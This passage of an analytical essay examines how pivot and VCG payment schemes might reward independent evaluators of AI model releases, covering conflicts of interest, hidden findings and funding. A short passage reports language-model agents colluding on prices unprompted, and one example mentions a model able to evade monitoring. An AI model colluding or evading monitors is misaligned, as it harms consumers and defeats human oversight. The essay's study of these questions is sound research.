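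Ordinary commercial pressure can resemble either bribe. If a developer cuts every evaluator's budget after a delayed release, it has changed their stakes. If it reads the reports and invites back only the friendlier evaluators, it is rewarding them for their reports, even if nobody mentions a deal. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, can't deal with developers using future access this way. Pivot payments can't either, unless someone other than the developer controls access.

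### Rules against pay that depends on findings

Evaluators' own rules are mostly meant to keep such money away from them. The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators inside AI companies to have no other significant commercial business with those companies, which would rule out C's deal, and to refuse any payment or reward that depends on what they find.

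A pivot payment is hard to reconcile with that last condition. If the body pays a fee of 100, A keeps 70 when its report stops the release and 100 when it doesn't. Someone who saw only those two sums would reasonably conclude that the body was paying evaluators to keep quiet. The letter also calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after unflattering conclusions, but A loses 30 here because of such a conclusion.

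AEF-1 seems to point the same way. According to Bak-Coleman's quotations, it requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, says it meets the standard partly by never accepting funding contingent on its results. It does ask some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, and discloses when they do. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, a policy for assessments of clinical AI, more narrowly prohibits fees that depend on *favourable* findings. Even that rule would be hard to reconcile with a scheme that leaves A with more money when it raises no objection.

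Financial auditing has had such rules for longer. Under Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an auditor is not independent if it receives a contingent fee from its audit client, meaning one whose amount depends on what the auditor finds. The Commission's definition exempts fees fixed by courts or other public authorities. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US auditors, later adopted a narrower exemption in its own rules, which exempts these fees only if they do not depend on a finding or result.

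Defenders of pivot payments could reply that these rules address a different danger, that of a company paying for the good news it wants. A neutral body has no preferred result, and it calculates A's charge from B's and C's reports, so A can't reduce the charge by softening its own report unless it also gives up the delay. Such a body is conceivable. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution that would both accredit and fund evaluators, and Stan describes California's SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

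The reply is right about motives and answers part of the objection. But the Forum's letter covers any contingent reward, whoever pays it. A practical argument for such a blunt rule is that readers can check whether an evaluator's income depends on its findings much more easily than whether that dependence is harmless. A neutral payer would also have to explain to the public why only the evaluator that gave the warning had to pay.

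### An evaluator without a stake

Independence rules also weaken the scheme when they work. Anthropic says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. Suppose a fourth evaluator, D, meets these conditions so fully that release and delay are worth the same to it. D's stake is zero, so its honest report is zero whether it finds that the model can plan a cyberattack or finds nothing.

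If D cannot change the decision, it is indifferent among all possible reports. If it can, it would have to pay to do so and would get nothing in return. Suppose the other evaluators' reports total +30 and D has found something alarming. D can stop the release by reporting −40, but it then owes 30. Under a flat fee, D would still have no financial reason to be honest, but it could give the warning without losing money.

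So the scheme gives the strongest incentive for truthful reporting to evaluators with something to gain or lose, whom independence rules try to exclude. In practice D might still report the danger because its staff care about the result or their reputations. If those concerns can be valued in money, D has a stake after all; otherwise, its honesty is due to something other than the payments.

### AI agents as participants

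Some participants might be AI agents, either modules of a single system or models that decide what an evaluation organisation reports. Limited cash is less of a problem for them, because an engineer can deduct charges from an agent's score and let the score fall without limit.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) argues that agents built on language models fall outside the theory. A model may prefer release under one prompt and delay under another, so it has no single true stake to report. Guo presents a theorem that, for any Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment rule, there is a set of prompts under which honesty is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

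Guo's proof contains a sign error. It defines the payment as the others' total for the chosen option minus their total for the option the body would have chosen without the agent, and then subtracts this payment from the agent's welfare. Clarke's charge is the second total minus the first. With Guo's sign, B could claim +60 in the running example, bring about the release and receive 40 instead of paying 40, ending up 60 ahead. Lying would be profitable under that formula for anyone, human or machine, with or without a prompt.

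Correcting the sign removes the supposed gain from lying. Suppose that, under its current prompt, an agent prefers delay to release by some amount, and that the body would delay if the agent reported honestly. Lying to cause a release benefits the agent only if the others prefer release by more than that amount. But then the total would have favoured release under honest reporting, and the body would not have chosen delay. Once the prompt is fixed, the agent has a definite stake and the ordinary proof applies.

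Whoever writes the prompt sets the stake. If a developer could reword C's instructions so that its stake moved from +10 to +50, this would affect the decision as much as promising C business worth 40, at no cost to the developer. If the prompt changed between the report and the decision, even an honest report would be out of date.

Guo acknowledges that the troublesome prompts may be rare. In Guo's test of 500 instances of strategic games, changing the prompt reversed preferences in 1.5% to 3.1% of cases, depending on the model. Ordinary failures to find the best move were far more common, at 11% to 19%. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, all long out of date, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

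Guo recommends rules that are obviously strategy-proof, meaning that a participant's worst result from honesty is at least as good as its best result from lying. The pivot payment fails that test because A's worst result from honesty is a loss of 50, while by reporting −20 it might get a delay without paying, if the others also opposed the release. A has to compare the reports case by case to see that honesty is never worse, and students in the laboratory found that kind of reasoning hard.

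Other tests suggest that agents manage this reasoning fairly well, though unevenly. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put agents in a sealed-bid VCG auction and found that their truthfulness varied by model. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules for pairing participants, some of which make an honest ranking each participant's best choice. Those rules mostly led agents to tell the truth, and the agents behaved more as the theory predicts than people do. The strength of the effect depended on the model and the prompt, and simpler rules seemed more robust.

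Agents that are good at pursuing their own interests may also be good at pursuing shared ones. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which language models setting prices for competing sellers charged more than the competitive level without any instruction to collude.

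## Why an honest report of a stake is not an honest report of a finding

A pivot payment gives an evaluator a reason to report truthfully how much it values a release, but the public mostly wants to know what the evaluator found. An evaluator can report its stake honestly and still withhold its finding, and it has the least reason to disclose the finding when the danger is to someone else.

### Private and interdependent values

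People have private values when each person's stake depends only on what that person knows. A resident asked about a new park knows how often they would walk in it, and a neighbour's opinion wouldn't change that. Values are interdependent when one person's information changes what the decision is worth to another. The usual example is an auction of drilling rights, because one company's geological test would change what every bidder ought to pay. *Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) adds the example of modern art. A collector cares what other bidders think of a painting because they may know more and because their opinions affect its resale price.

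The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy relies on private values. Groves built these into his model of a conglomerate through two conditions. First, each division's circumstances are statistically independent of the others', so a manager's observations reveal nothing about other divisions. Second, each division's profit depends on its own circumstances and on decisions by its manager and the head, not on circumstances in other divisions. Groves needed independence because otherwise a manager who received a colleague's message through the head might learn more from it about their own division than the head had.

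Evaluators of a single model violate both conditions. If METR found that a model could evade monitoring, Apollo Research would be more likely to find the same thing. The discovery would also change the value of a release to anyone whose reputation or business depended on the model. In the running example, the stakes of −50, +20 and +10 were settled facts. But if A's −50 reflects a flaw that only A has seen, B may be honestly reporting a mistaken +20.

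### A flaw that never comes out

Suppose there are only two evaluators, A and B, with new stakes, still in thousands of dollars. A's tests have shown whether the model has a serious flaw, but A gains 5 from a release either way. A release is worth +40 to B if the model is sound and −20 if it is flawed. B puts the chance of a flaw at 25%, so B's expected stake is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25.

Under the ordinary pivot rule, A reports 5 and B reports 25. The body releases the model, and nobody pays because neither evaluator is pivotal. If the model is flawed, which happens one time in four, the release leaves the two evaluators worse off by 15 in total. Both reported their stakes honestly, but A did not disclose its finding. Without that disclosure, the pair loses 3.75 on average, which is also the value of A's finding to them.

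The obvious remedy is for the body to ask A for its finding and work out B's stake from the answer. Suppose it then uses the simpler Groves payment, which pays A an amount equal to B's stake in the chosen option.

| A's report | Decision | A's own gain | B's stake, as calculated | A's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | Release | 5 | +40 | 45 |
| Flaw | Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results are the same whether or not the flaw exists, so A does 45 better by hiding it. The proof relied on A's report being unable to change the value credited to B for a given decision, but here A's report does change that value. Subtracting a fixed charge from both rows leaves the gap at 45. If the body instead recalculates the pivot charge from A's reported finding, A is never pivotal, because B's calculated stake already favours the same decision. A then gets 5 for hiding the flaw and nothing for reporting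 it, so A still does better by hiding it.

The body could pay A for reporting a flaw, but it would have to know A's stake to set the right amount. If A stood to gain 5 from a release, a payment of 5 would exactly offset that gain, and A would have no reason to lie. If A's stake were 8, it would still hide a real flaw. If its stake were 3, it would report a flaw even when there was none, because the payment would exceed its stake.

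### When the finding also affects the evaluator's own stake

The problem is milder if the flaw would hurt A too. Suppose A's reputation would suffer if a flaw came to light after a release, so that A gains 8 from releasing a sound model but only 4 from releasing a flawed one. Suppose also that A's tests give a probability of a flaw, p, instead of a definite answer. The stakes in a release are then:

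- A: 8 − 4p
- B: 40 − 60p
- Total: 48 − 64p

The total is positive when p is below 75%, so that is when the body should release the model.

The body can get an honest p from A by calculating the charge at the tipping point instead of at the p that A reports. At the tipping point of 75%, a release is worth +5 to A and −5 to B, so the body charges A 5 for any release. A then wants a release only when 8 − 4p is more than 5, that is, when p is below 75%. As in the ordinary pivot payment, A can't change the price through its report.

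Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean studied auctions with interdependent values in 1985, and *Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) generalised Vickrey's auction to such values. The result applies when a single number can summarise each bidder's private information and that information affects the bidder's own value more than a close rival's. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1998) gives a similar condition for public decisions. With two options, any news that makes a release more attractive to the evaluator must also make it more attractive to the group as a whole.

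An evaluator that also sells repairs could violate this condition. Suppose A gains 4 from the release of a sound model and 8 from the release of a flawed one, because the flaw brings it repair work. A payment for reporting a flaw must be at least 8 to make A report a real one and at most 4 to keep A from inventing one, so no payment can do both.

Dasgupta and Maskin give an example with two oil drillers. The first has low fixed costs, so it should drill a small field, while the second has low running costs and should drill a large one. Only the first has tested the ground. A field of 0.8 units is worth 0.6 to the first driller and 0.4 to the second. A field of 2 units is worth 3 to the first and 4 to the second. The first driller will admit that a field is large only if it receives at least 3 for giving up the rights. With that payment on offer, it would also claim that a small field was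 large, and collect 3 instead of earning 0.6.

Even where the scheme works, it guarantees that honesty is an evaluator's best choice only if the others report their findings honestly, whatever those findings are. Economists call this an ex post equilibrium, because nobody regrets having been honest once all the findings are known. It is weaker than a dominant strategy because if B also had a finding and lied about it, the body would misjudge A's stake as well as B's, and A might do better by shading its own report to compensate. Jehiel and Moldovanu cite a 1988 result by Steven Williams and Roy Radner that dominant strategies and efficient decisions are in general incompatible when values are interdependent.

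The body also has to know how each possible finding would affect everyone's stakes. Dasgupta and Maskin think this is too much to ask of an auctioneer. In their auction, bidders instead submit a schedule of what they would bid for each value the good might have to their rivals. Evaluators could in principle do the same, though filling in such a schedule seems much harder than reporting one number.

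### Two private facts and one choice

A real evaluator knows at least two things that the body does not: what it found and what its relationship with the developer is worth. *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* (Bikhchandani, 2006) describes the same structure in an auction where a bidder has one estimate of the good's value to everyone and another of its special value to them. The other bidders care only about the first estimate, so one number can't convey both.

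Suppose A still gains 8 from the release of a sound model and 4 from the release of a flawed one, and may also have a contract that pays 4 if the model is released. A's stake is then 8 both when it has the contract and knows of a flaw (4 + 4) and when it has no contract and knows that the model is sound. Under any rule the body announces, A chooses among possible reports, each leading to some chance of release and some payment. With a stake of 8, A ranks those reports the same way in both cases, so the body can't get it to choose a delay when the model is flawed and a release when it is sound.

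Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved a general version of this. No payment rule always produces the right decision if an evaluator has information that matters to others but not to itself, and that information should sometimes change the decision. They assume that each evaluator's information is independent of the others'. They require only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest, not that it be a dominant strategy or that the budget balance. The result holds even when one participant's information has only a tiny effect on another's stake, although the losses would presumably be tiny too.

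A finding can affect everyone, including the evaluator that holds it. Suppose an evaluator has one finding about an immediate release and another about a limited release, and both change its own stake and the group's total. The right decision is then possible only if the evaluator trades off the two findings at the same rate as the group does. The rates match when values are private or when a finding affects everyone equally, but otherwise they would match only by coincidence.

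Requiring an ex post equilibrium is even more restrictive. *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that if participants each have several pieces of information and their values are interdependent, then for almost every way in which stakes might depend on findings, the only rules that meet this requirement choose the same option whatever anyone reports. The theorem covers rules that don't use lotteries.

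Bikhchandani found an exception to the impossibility result, but it doesn't help with AI releases. The result requires that at least two people care about the difference between any two outcomes. In an ordinary auction, a losing bidder doesn't care whether a rival gets the painting or the seller keeps it, so the auctioneer can avoid the problem cases by withholding the painting when the two highest values are close. A release affects all the evaluators at once, so it fits this condition much better than the sale of a painting does.

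A body could settle for decisions that are reasonably good instead of perfect. Cohen and colleagues studied this for public projects, under the mild assumption that a person's own information matters less to them when other people's information is already favourable. A body that picks one of m projects at random gets, on average, at least 1/m of the best possible total value. They constructed a case in which no rule can guarantee more than that if honesty must remain the best choice even for someone who knows how the rule's coin flips will land. This is a worst case, and rules may do better in typical ones. They also show that a body can guarantee a quarter of the best total if it can exclude people from a project, as with a library or a swimming pool. A developer can deny people access to a model, but that doesn't protect them from a cyberattack someone else carries out with it.

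### Comparing evaluators who tested the same model

These impossibility results mostly assume that findings are independent, but evaluators who test the same model have correlated findings. This violates one of Groves's conditions and also gives the body a new source of information. An evaluator that has seen a flaw expects the others to have seen it too, so if its payment depends on their reports, it expects a different amount than an evaluator that has seen nothing would.

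Crémer and McLean showed in 1985 and 1988 that a designer can use such correlations to reach efficient decisions. Jehiel and Moldovanu object that the resulting payments are not very intuitive and may have to be unlimited. Unlimited payments would be a serious problem for a nonprofit with a fixed budget.

*Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) describes a gentler version with two stages. The body first asks only for findings, and pays a small reward to each evaluator whose report matches the majority. It then publishes the probability of a flaw, calculated from all the reports. Once everyone knows that probability, nobody's remaining private information affects anyone else's stake. Values are then private again, so the body can run an ordinary pivot scheme on the stakes.

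Suppose three evaluators each think there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and each has a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the others are honest, an evaluator that reports its result truthfully has a 91% chance of being in the majority, while one that reports the opposite has a 27% chance. If an evaluator could gain at most 5 by hiding a flaw, a reward of 8 for being in the majority would be enough to keep it honest.

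The incentive reverses when flaws are hard to find. Suppose each test catches a real flaw only 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and A has found a flaw. If A reports it, the chance that at least one of the other two evaluators agrees is 51%. If A denies it, the chance that at least one of them also reports nothing is 91%, so A expects a larger reward for keeping quiet. The body could correct this by paying more for agreement about a flaw than for agreement that there is none, and McLean and Postlewaite's general scheme adjusts rewards to what evaluators expect of one another. But the body would need a good estimate of how often each test misses a flaw.

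Small rewards are enough only if each evaluator is "informationally small", meaning that its report is unlikely to change the published probability by much. If only one evaluator has found a dangerous capability, that evaluator is informationally large, and the public most needs its report.

### Paying on what happens afterwards

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, avoids the impossibility results by adding a second round of reports after the decision. The earlier theorems assume that the body asks participants only what they know before the decision. But after a release, B will find out whether it has gained 40 or lost 20, and can infer something about what A knew. In Mezzetti's scheme, the body collects findings, makes the decision, and then asks everyone how it turned out for them. Each evaluator receives the total of the others' reported results, or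 pays it if it is negative.

In the hidden-flaw example, A gains 5 from the release, and B reports a loss of 20, which the body charges to A.

| Model | A's report | Decision | B's result | A's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | No flaw | Release | −20 | −15 |
| Flawed | Flaw | Delay | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | No flaw | Release | +40 | 45 |
| Sound | Flaw | Delay | 0 | 0 |

A does best by reporting the truth in both cases, and the body doesn't need to know A's stake. A can no longer collect the 40 by hiding the flaw, because the payment now depends on B's experience and not on A's account of the model. Mezzetti (2003) shows in an earlier working paper, *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, that such a scheme can always produce efficient decisions when participants' private information is independent, however many pieces each participant has.

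Honesty is again an equilibrium and not a dominant strategy, since it depends on B reporting its result truthfully. B's payment doesn't depend on that report, so B has no reason to lie, but it has no financial reason to be careful either. Participation is also a problem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of a buyer and a seller in which a scheme of this type leads to honest reports and efficient trades but never guarantees that both sides want to take part.

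The scheme's biggest weakness for AI safety is that a delay produces no evidence of whether the warning was right. If A reports the flaw and the body delays the release, nobody sees the loss of 20 that B has escaped. This does no harm in the theoretical model, because A compares the delay with what it knows would follow a release. In practice, an evaluator that wrongly calls a model safe can be caught after the release, but one whose false warning delays the release can't. Suppose a rival of the developer secretly offers A 50 to raise a false alarm about a sound model. A gives up 45 to gain 50, and no later event exposes the lie. If the developer secretly paid A the same sum to hide a real flaw, B's loss would at least expose A.

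For the same reason, A may never get credit for an honest warning. Critics can say the danger was imaginary, and A has no disaster to cite as evidence. A limited release would produce some evidence at lower risk, though perhaps not about the rare misuse that worries evaluators most.

Payments made after a release also work less well when harm is rare. Mezzetti notes that B's result doesn't have to reveal the flaw, as long as it reflects the flaw correctly on average. Suppose a flawed model usually works well and brings B its 40, but one time in ten it causes a disaster that costs B 560. B's average is still −20, and if A can pay the full amount, hiding the flaw still gives A an average of −15. But if A can pay no more than 100, its result is 45 nine times out of ten and −95 the other time, an average of +31, so hiding the flaw is profitable again. The body might also have to wait years to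 settle the payments, and it would count harm to the public only if somebody reported that harm as a participant.

### Paying for the investigation

So far we have assumed that A gets its finding without effort. In reality, evaluators have to decide how hard to look, and a payment that makes them report their findings honestly may still give them little reason to look hard.

With private values, the pivot payment gives an evaluator the right incentive to test. Suppose A knows nothing about the flaw and gains 5 from a release either way, while B can run a test before reporting its stake. Without the test, B reports 25, and it loses 20 if a flawed model is released. If the test reveals a flaw, B reports −20, the body delays the release and B pays a pivot charge of 5. The test therefore saves B 15 one time in four, or 3.75 on average. A and B together gain the same amount from the test, so B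 will run it whenever it costs less than it is worth to the group.

If A is the one that can run the test, the ordinary pivot payment gives it no reason to do so, because A gains 5 from a release regardless of the result. The tipping-point scheme does only slightly better. In the earlier version, A gains 8 from the release of a sound model and 4 from a flawed one, and pays 5 for any release. A quarter of the time, the test saves A a net loss of 1, so A would spend at most 0.25 on it. But releasing the flawed model would cost the two evaluators a combined 16, so the test is worth 4 to the group, and A's incentive to run it is a sixteenth of what it should be.

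An evaluator can also have too strong an incentive to test. Suppose a flaw changes A's stake from +20 to −20 and changes the stake of B, which sells repairs, from −5 to +10. The tipping point is now a 60% chance of a flaw, and the scheme pays A 4 for a release. With the chance of a flaw still at 25%, A would spend up to 4 on a test that is worth only 2.5 to the group.

Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki proved the general result in 2002. According to Mezzetti, payments that lead to efficient decisions also reward the right amount of investigation when values are private. When values are interdependent, no scheme that relies only on reports made before the decision achieves both efficient decisions and the right amount of investigation, and participants investigate too much or too little. AI evaluators seem more likely to investigate too little, since a dangerous flaw usually matters far more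 to other people than to the organisation testing for it.

Mezzetti's two-stage scheme corrects this because it gives A the group's whole gain from a good decision. In the hidden-flaw example, A would get 30 on average by skipping the test and reporting no flaw, and 33.75 by running it. A would therefore spend up to 3.75 on the test, which is exactly what the test is worth. But Mezzetti finds that a scheme with this property generally can't balance its budget.

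Effort matters beyond the cost of acquiring information. In *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, Cohen and Loeb (1984) suppose that the conglomerate's managers dislike working hard. In a version without uncertainty, a reinterpreted Groves payment still gives each manager a dominant strategy, but headquarters ends up treating the managers' effort as a cost to the firm. A body that used such payments would likewise get only as much testing as was worth the evaluators' effort, which might be less than it wanted. Profit sharing does worse, because a manager may send false information to change how much capital the division receives and then put in less effort.

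*How to share it out* (Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer, 2015) examines a similar combination of false reports and low effort in teams. Its example is a doctor who neglects a patient during a procedure and then blames the outcome on the patient's initial condition, which only the doctor had assessed. An evaluator could similarly test a model superficially and blame its complexity or poor access. The paper's remedy is to divide the team's output partly according to a ranking of how hard each member worked, even if that ranking is imperfect. Evaluators might be ranked by their logs of tests and computing time, though these would measure activity better than insight. If team members differ in how much they contribute, the remedy generally works only when one member alone has private information. A panel of specialists, each hired to find something the others would miss, doesn't meet that condition.

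## Why the payments cannot balance, and who would fund them

In the running example A pays 30, and the money has to leave the group. If nobody could use it, the scheme would be worse for the three evaluators than wrongly releasing the model. The delay and the charge leave them 30 worse off in total, whereas releasing the model and charging nobody would have left them only 20 worse off. Other versions of the payment need money from outside. No version balances in every case, so someone outside the group has to receive any surplus or cover any deficit.

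### Surpluses and deficits

Paying A's 30 to B and C would give them a reason to exaggerate, though they seem the natural recipients because they wanted the release that A prevented. If they split the payment, each gets 15. But A's charge is the sum of their reports, so either can raise it by reporting more. Suppose B reports 35 instead of 20. The total becomes −5, so the body still delays, but A now pays 45 and B's share rises from 15 to 22.5. C can do the same. If C reports 25 while B reports 35, the total becomes +10 and the body releases the model by mistake.

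The simpler Groves payment, which gives each evaluator the others' reported total for the chosen option, has the opposite problem. Suppose three evaluators have stakes of 40, 20 and 10 in favour of release. They receive 30, 50 and 60 respectively. The payments total 140, twice the combined stake of 70, because each stake is counted in the other two evaluators' payments. With ten evaluators, the bill would be nine times the combined stake. Under the pivot payment, these three evaluators would neither pay nor receive anything, since none of them is pivotal.

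### Why no adjustment removes the imbalance

The body can add a term to each evaluator's payment, as long as that evaluator's own report can't change the term. No choice of these terms makes the payments sum to zero, and an example with two evaluators is enough to show this.

Suppose each evaluator may report any stake from −5 to +5. The body must use a Groves payment to make honesty a dominant strategy and always reach the right decision. When it releases the model, each evaluator receives the other's reported stake plus an added term. When it delays, each receives only the added term. Let f(r) be the first evaluator's added term when the second reports r, and g(r) the second's added term when the first reports r. The proof uses only four combinations of reports.

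| First report | Second report | Decision | Sum of the two payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Release | 2 + f(1) + g(1) |
| 1 | −3 | Delay | f(−3) + g(1) |
| −3 | 1 | Delay | f(1) + g(−3) |
| −3 | −3 | Delay | f(−3) + g(−3) |

Balance requires every sum in the last column to be zero. Adding the top and bottom rows gives 2 + f(1) + f(−3) + g(1) + g(−3) = 0. Adding the two middle rows gives f(1) + f(−3) + g(1) + g(−3) = 0. These equations contradict each other, so the payments cannot balance.

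The proof also shows that the body's choice of terms can shift the imbalance between cases but not remove it. Whatever terms it picks, its total net revenue from the two cases where the evaluators disagree is 2 more than its total from the two cases where they agree. The pivot payment collects 1 in each case of disagreement and nothing otherwise. The simpler payment costs the body 2 when both evaluators report 1 and breaks even otherwise.

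Whether the payments can balance depends on the range of possible stakes. If an evaluator's stake could only be 1 or −3, the body could charge nobody, release the model if both evaluators reported 1, and withhold it otherwise. Neither evaluator would gain by lying, and the decision would always be right.

Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1975 that the payments cannot balance in general. Green and Laffont, in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, credit him, Mark Walker and their own earlier work, each for a different setting. They say the usual response is to add an artificial participant, such as a government, that absorbs any surplus or deficit. If that participant's money counts as much as anyone else's, the outcome is efficient for the enlarged group.

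### A question that does balance

Payments can sometimes balance when the body chooses from a continuous scale. *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) gives the exact condition for smooth problems. The group's total value must split into parts that each omit at least one participant's report, so that the body can assign each part to a participant whose report it omits. With two participants, this fails whenever both can affect the decision, except in rare special cases.

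With three or more evaluators, the payments can balance in one well-known case. Suppose the body is choosing how long to delay a release, and each evaluator loses x²/2 when the delay differs from its preferred length by x months. The best delay is then the average of the preferred lengths. If A prefers 12 months, B 3 and C none, the body delays for 5. One set of payments that keeps honest reporting a dominant strategy has A pay 11.5, B receive 11 and C receive 0.5, which sums to zero. If A exaggerated and reported 15 months, the delay would grow to 6 months and A's loss from the delay would fall by 6.5, but its payment would rise by 8.

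Groves and Loeb discovered this case. It depends heavily on the squared costs, and Laffont and Maskin conjecture that it is the only nontrivial case that balances. It would not fit an evaluator that thinks a dangerous model will be just as dangerous in a year, or one whose losses grow at a different rate from the others'.

### Balancing the payments by charging for averages

In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, published a scheme whose payments always balance. It charges participants for the harm their reports cause on average, rather than the harm in the particular case. The charge therefore depends only on the participant's own report and on what everyone believes about the others. Because the other participants can't influence the charge, the body can give them the money without giving them a reason to misreport.

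Suppose there are only two evaluators. A's stake is −50 or −10 and B's is +20 or +60, with each possibility equally likely. The body should release the model unless the stakes are −50 and +20. If A reports −50 instead of −10, it prevents a release worth 20 to B half the time, so the body charges A 10 and gives the money to B. If B reports +60 instead of +20, it causes a release worth −50 to A half the time, so the body charges B 25 and gives the money to A.

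Honesty now pays. If A's stake is −50, an honest report costs it 25 on average from releases plus the charge of 10, while claiming −10 would bring a certain release and a loss of 50. If B's stake is +20, honesty earns it 10 on average, while claiming +60 would earn 20 and cost 25. (Both calculations leave out what each evaluator receives from the other, which its own report can't change.)

The drawback is that honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. If B always claimed +60, the body would release the model whatever A reported, so if A's stake were −50, it would save 10 by claiming −10. Wrong beliefs can also give A a reason to lie. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B's stake is +60, it expects to lose 55 by being honest and 50 by lying, so it lies.

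The body would therefore need to estimate how likely each possible stake is, and the evaluators would need to agree with its estimates. That seems difficult, because nobody has run such a scheme before and the stakes depend on confidential contracts. The simple version also assumes that an evaluator can infer nothing about the others' stakes from its own, which will often be untrue of evaluators who test the same model.

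### Returning part of the surplus

Other economists have tried to return as much of the surplus as possible while keeping honest reporting a dominant strategy. Martin Bailey (1997) proposed giving each participant an equal fraction of the charges that the body would have collected without that participant, so nobody can affect their own rebate. In the running example, A would have paid 10 without B's report and 20 without C's, so B gets a third of 10 and C gets a third of 20. Without A, nobody would have paid anything, so A gets nothing back. The rebates return 10 of the 30.

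But the same formula can pay out more than the body collects. If A's stake were −50 and B's and C's were +49 each, the body would release the model and collect 1 each from B and C. If either B or C were absent, A would have paid 49 to stop the release. The rebates would total nearly 33, but the body would have collected only 2.

Ruggiero Cavallo (2006) found a safer formula. It bases each participant's rebate on the smallest total the body could have collected for any report by that participant, with the others' reports held fixed. This works well in auctions. If three people bid 100, 80 and 60 for a painting, the winner pays 80 and the formula returns about 67 of it. Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer (2009) worked out the largest share of the payments that an auctioneer of identical items can guarantee to return. For a fixed number of items, that share approaches 100% as the number of bidders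 grows.

In the running example, Cavallo's formula returns nothing if evaluators may report any number. If B had reported −10 or less, it would have backed A's objection strongly enough that A was no longer pivotal, and nobody would have paid. The smallest total payment possible under some report from B is therefore zero, so B's rebate is zero. The same goes for A and C, since any evaluator could have sided with the other two so strongly that neither of them was pivotal.

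The formula could return 10 of the 30 if the body knew that B and C could not lose from a release. But a body worried about undisclosed deals can't know that, because a competitor of the developer might be paying B or C.

The body could also pick one evaluator at random, ignore its report, and give it all the charges. If it ignored C, it would delay the release and A would pay C 20. If it ignored B, A would pay B 10. These payments balance exactly, and honest reporting remains a dominant strategy for the others. But one time in three the body would ignore A, the only evaluator that objects, and release the model.

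### Why evaluators may refuse to take part

Green and Laffont point out that participants have a reason to join even though the pivot payment never subsidises them. This is true of residents near a proposed bridge, who are affected by the decision whether or not they report. But an organisation can avoid both a stake in the decision and the charges by never becoming an evaluator.

The fixed fee solves this with outside money. Without that money, voluntary participation can be impossible even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium. For example, the two evaluators with uncertain stakes have an average combined gain of 17.5 if the body always makes the right decision. Suppose each knows its stake before it joins, and will join only if it expects not to lose.

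An A with a stake of −10 could claim −50. The body would then release the model half the time, with payments large enough that an A whose stake really was −50 would not lose. Each release hurts this A by 40 less, so it would come out at least 20 ahead on average. To keep it honest, the scheme must leave it at least 20 ahead when it reports truthfully. The same is true of a B with a stake of +60, which could claim +20. Each evaluator has the more favourable stake half the time, so the scheme must leave the pair at least 20 ahead on average. They have only 17.5 to share, so the other 2.5 must come from outside the pair.

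Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general result in 1983 for a buyer and a seller. The problem eases if evaluators commit before they learn their stakes. Under the scheme that charges for averages, A would expect to lose 10 and B to gain 27.5, so B could pay A 15 at the start and both would be willing to join. But real evaluators probably know too much about their stakes before they commit. Accenture, for example, knows what business it does with Anthropic before anyone tests the next model.

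### The developer as payer

An outside payer is therefore hard to avoid, and it needs to be unable to sway the reports. It should also not profit from a particular pattern of reports, but a payer that keeps the pivot charges profits from disagreement. With fees of 100 each, it pays 300 for a panel whose members all agree and a net 270 for A, B and C. If the payer replaced C with an evaluator whose stake was +29, the body would still delay the release, but A would pay 49.

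A payer with that motive would look for evaluators with opposed interests and avoid hiring two that might raise the same objection, because a duplicated objection produces no charge. Choosing evaluators with opposed interests may do little harm, since the AI Evaluator Forum, in its letter, asks companies to use evaluators with differing viewpoints and to let them explain publicly where their conclusions differ. But avoiding evaluators that might raise the same objection would discourage the repetition that makes a warning credible.

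The developer has a much larger interest in the decision itself. Suppose it chooses the panel and replaces C with an evaluator whose stake is +31. The total is now +1, so the body releases the model. B pays 19 and the new evaluator pays 30. If the developer keeps the charges, it gets its release and collects 49, even though nobody has lied and it has not bribed anyone.

Developers already pay for a good deal of evaluation. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Of these 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The rest came from a small group of outside evaluators who worked for several developers, and in some cases the developers they helped evaluate had funded them. The paper relies on disclosures by evaluators and funders, so it could miss some funding ties.

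Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It would prefer pooled or government money.

### A pooled industry fund

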